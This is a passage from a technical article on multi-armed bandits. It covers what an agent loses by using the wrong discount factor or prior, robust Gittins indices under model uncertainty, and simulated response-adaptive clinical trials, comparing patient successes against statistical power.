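This suggests that an agent unsure of its γ should assume a high one, but that advice doesn't always hold. The next table repeats the test on the coin with a safe arm and on the loop of 50 gambles, each paying 1 or −10 with equal probability. The first two rows use γ = 0.9 and 0.99, and the loop uses 0.99 and 0.999. In each row, an agent with one of the two discount factors follows the plan that is better for the other. The percentages give the extra regret as a share of the most a fully informed agent could gain over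 always playing safe.

| Problem | Extra regret, agent too patient | Extra regret, agent too impatient |
|---|---|---|
| One trial settles everything | 0.14 (35%) | 3.46 (87%) |
| Coin and safe arm | 0.12 (12%) | 0.99 (10%) |
| Loop of 50 gambles | 147 (295%) | 256 (51%) |

Too little patience loses more reward than too much in every row, largely because all the totals are bigger when the horizon is longer. Relative to the reward at stake, the two errors are about equally bad with the coin, but too much patience is far worse in the loop. The one-trial example is lopsided because exploring there takes a single step with a small, bounded loss, whereas exploring the loop takes 50 steps and loses 4.5 on each.

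An agent that is unsure of γ should average the weights $\gamma^t$, not γ itself. Suppose the chance of the game ending after each step is either 10% or 1%, with equal probability. The expected length is then 55 steps, while using the average γ of 0.945 would give 18. In the one-trial example, a 4% chance that γ is 0.99 rather than 0.9 is enough to make trying the new arm better than never trying it.

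When the agent considers a range of possible ending rates, the weights on future rewards no longer fall geometrically. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the weight on time t as $(1+t/b)^{-a}$ for a gamma-distributed belief with parameters a and b. As the game goes on, the agent lowers its estimate of the ending rate and becomes more patient. The Gittins theorem needs geometric discounting, so it doesn't apply to this agent.

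### What a wrong prior costs

At γ = 0.99, trying the new arm is right whenever its chance of being good is above 1.5%. An agent that estimates this chance at 10% can be wrong by a factor of six and still choose correctly. At γ = 0.9 the threshold is 13%, so a smaller error is enough to make the agent choose wrongly, but it loses little when the true chance is close to the threshold. If the true chance is 15%, the agent loses only 0.09 in expected discounted reward by declining.

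Confident mistakes are much worse. If γ = 0.99 and the agent puts the chance at 1% when it is really 50%, it declines, gives up 19.7 in expected reward, and never discovers the error.

An agent with no prior could judge each plan by its worst case. Maximising average reward is equivalent to minimising average regret, but the equivalence doesn't hold for worst cases. The worst case for trying the new arm is that it is bad. Trying then earns less than declining, so an agent that maximises its worst-case reward declines. But trying never has a regret above 0.6, while declining has a regret of 4 at γ = 0.9 if the arm is good. Of these two plans, an agent that minimises its worst-case regret therefore chooses to try.

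Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2021), in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, studied the first kind of caution. Their agent has a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of plausible probability models for each arm and values every plan by the least favourable one. They work with costs, but in terms of rewards their index is

$$\tilde g=\sup_{\tau\ge1}\;\inf_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}.$$

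If the agent believes only that the new arm's chance of being good is between 5% and 30%, the arm's index is the ordinary index for a 5% chance. That is 0.34 at γ = 0.9 and 0.84 at γ = 0.99, compared with 0.53 and 0.92 when the agent puts the chance at exactly 10%. Doubt about the model therefore reduces exploration, whereas a UCB agent explores more when it is uncertain. This contrast was the starting point of their work.

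Playing the arm with the best robust index is optimal only in a weaker sense than in the classical theorem. In the usual worst-case Bellman equation, an opponent picks the least favourable model at each step. The opponent's choice for one arm can depend on the states of the others, which destroys the independence that the index relies on.

Cohen and Treetanthiploet instead adapt Weber's casino argument. Because their arms have costs, the casino pays the gambler, and it raises the payment on an arm whenever the gambler would otherwise quit. The index policy keeps the running total of these payments as low as possible, and the gambler exactly breaks even with them under the least favourable model. The policy is therefore optimal for an agent who receives the payments.

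Such payments would not change the choice of an agent that maximises an ordinary average, but they can change the choice of a worst-case agent. Suppose one plan has an expected cost between 3 and 4, and another between 0 and 5. A worst-case agent prefers the first, because its cost is at most 4. If someone promises to refund half the combined cost of both plans, whichever the agent picks, the worst net cost becomes 2 for the first plan and 1 for the second, so the agent switches to the second.

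They also simulated 50 arms over 10,000 plays, with ten free trials of each arm at the start. With γ = 0.9999, a moderate amount of caution lowered typical regret and made it vary less between runs, but too much caution raised it. The UCB rule was still exploring heavily after 10,000 plays and had high regret. These tests measured undiscounted regret, so they show that the index is a sensible general rule, but they don't show how much discounted reward it earns.

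### The clinical trial as a test case

Clinical trials are the usual motivating example for bandit theory. Villar and colleagues simulated a trial of 148 patients in which the standard treatment succeeds 30% of the time and a new one 50%. They ran each rule 10,000 times, using γ = 0.99 for the Gittins rule. Power is the probability that the final statistical test detects the new treatment's advantage.

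| Rule | Patients on the better treatment | Successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50.1% | 59.2 | 80.9% |
| Thompson sampling, toned down | 68.5% | 64.9 | 79.5% |
| UCB | 72.1% | 66.0 | 79.9% |
| Greedy | 78.2% | 67.8 | 22.8% |
| Gittins index | 86.2% | 70.2 | 36.4% |
| Index with a known last patient, equal weights | 87.8% | 70.7 | 28.2% |

The Gittins rule cures 11 more patients than equal randomisation does, and the largest possible gain is 15. Weighting all 148 patients equally, instead of discounting with γ = 0.99, adds only half a cure, so how the objective weights later patients hardly matters in a trial of this length.

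Statistical power falls because the Gittins rule assigns an average of only 19 patients to the standard treatment. This imbalance makes the standard error of the estimated difference about 45% larger than with 74 patients on each treatment.

The estimates are biased too. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, give the bias in a treatment's observed success rate $\hat p_k$ as

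$$-\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N_k,\hat p_k)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k]},$$

where $N_k$ is the number of patients who receive it. A treatment that starts badly gets few further patients, so its average has no chance to recover. Under the Gittins rule, the standard treatment's observed success rate averaged 23% when the truth was 30%. The new treatment therefore appeared to add 27 percentage points, when it really added 20.

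How much the low power matters depends on what happens after the trial. If doctors adopt the new treatment only when the test detects its advantage, expected successes per future patient are 0.089 lower after a Gittins trial than after a randomised one. About 124 future patients are then enough to cancel the Gittins trial's 11 extra successes. If doctors instead use whichever treatment did better in the trial, the Gittins trial produces more expected successes overall for a population of any size. The Gittins rule ended up on the wrong treatment in only 0.35% of runs, while the randomised trial would point to the wrong one about 0.6% of the time. Much of the disagreement between bandit theorists and trial statisticians is therefore about how a trial's result changes practice, which neither objective includes.

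### Modified designs

Villar and colleagues proposed a "controlled Gittins" design for trials with several new treatments. With K treatments in total, one patient in every K receives the standard one, and the Gittins rule allocates the rest. They tested it on 423 patients with four treatments, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the others 30%:

| Rule | Successes | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 148 | 81% |
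| Thompson sampling, toned down | 172 | 88% |
| Controlled Gittins | 182 | 93% |
| Gittins index | 198 | 43% |

The controlled design beats equal randomisation on both measures. Protecting the comparison group costs 16 of the pure rule's 50 extra successes.

Another variant adds a random amount to each index. The amount shrinks as a treatment gains patients but never disappears, so the design keeps trying every treatment, as Robbins's principle requires. In the two-treatment trial it had 78.5% power and 65.5 successes, nearly five fewer than the pure index.

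In a small trial of 80 patients with four treatments, modelled on a rare disease, even equal randomisation had only 30% power. The index with a known last patient cured 42.7 patients on average, against 36.0 for randomisation. The case for putting the trial's own patients first is strongest in a rare disease like this, since few patients outside the trial will ever need the answer.

The pure Gittins rule also has two practical drawbacks. It never randomises, so a doctor can predict the next treatment and choose whom to enrol accordingly. It also needs each patient's result before the next patient starts treatment. In *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 trials whose plans allowed early results to change how patients were allocated to treatments, and found a median wait of 56 days for the main outcome. At that pace, treating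 148 patients one at a time would take almost 23 years.

A "forward-looking" version randomises patients in blocks. The designer follows the Gittins rule through every possible set of results within a block, calculates the share of patients each treatment would receive on average, and uses that share as the treatment's randomisation probability. *A response‐adaptive randomization procedure for multi‐armed clinical trials with normally distributed outcomes* gives an example with a block of two patients and γ = 0.995.

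This version can still produce false positives if patients change over time. Robertson and colleagues describe a simulation of 100 patients with two equally good treatments. The test wrongly declared a difference about 5% of the time when success rates stayed constant, and almost 25% of the time when they rose by 24 percentage points during the trial. Rules that protect the comparison group were much more robust to this drift.

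### Whether trials have adopted these rules

In 2015, Villar and colleagues knew of no real trial that had used a bandit model. Trials that adapt to results have become more common since, but they mostly use other rules. Of the 65 trials Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 54 used Bayesian randomisation, the family that includes Thompson sampling. Nineteen fixed the comparison group's share of patients, a safeguard the controlled Gittins design also uses. Wilson and colleagues mention a planned trial with a bandit algorithm but don't describe the algorithm.

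In an early trial in 1985, researchers used an adaptive rule to test a heart-lung machine on critically ill newborns. Eleven babies received it and survived, and the only baby on conventional treatment died. Robertson and colleagues blame the controversy over that result for the scarcity of adaptive trials in the following 20 years.

Wilson and colleagues report that adaptive trials used 22% fewer patients than planned, on average. That is weak evidence for adaptive allocation itself, because most of these trials could also stop early. One counts as a 92% reduction because it closed after recruiting four patients.

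The latest reviews are more encouraging. In an editorial, Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) cite adaptive trials that supplied pivotal evidence for approving two drugs, lemborexant for insomnia and lecanemab for early Alzheimer's disease. But Das, Deliu and colleagues (2025), who plan a rare-disease trial around the method in *Implementing response-adaptive randomisation in stratified rare-disease trials*, still describe its use as limited.
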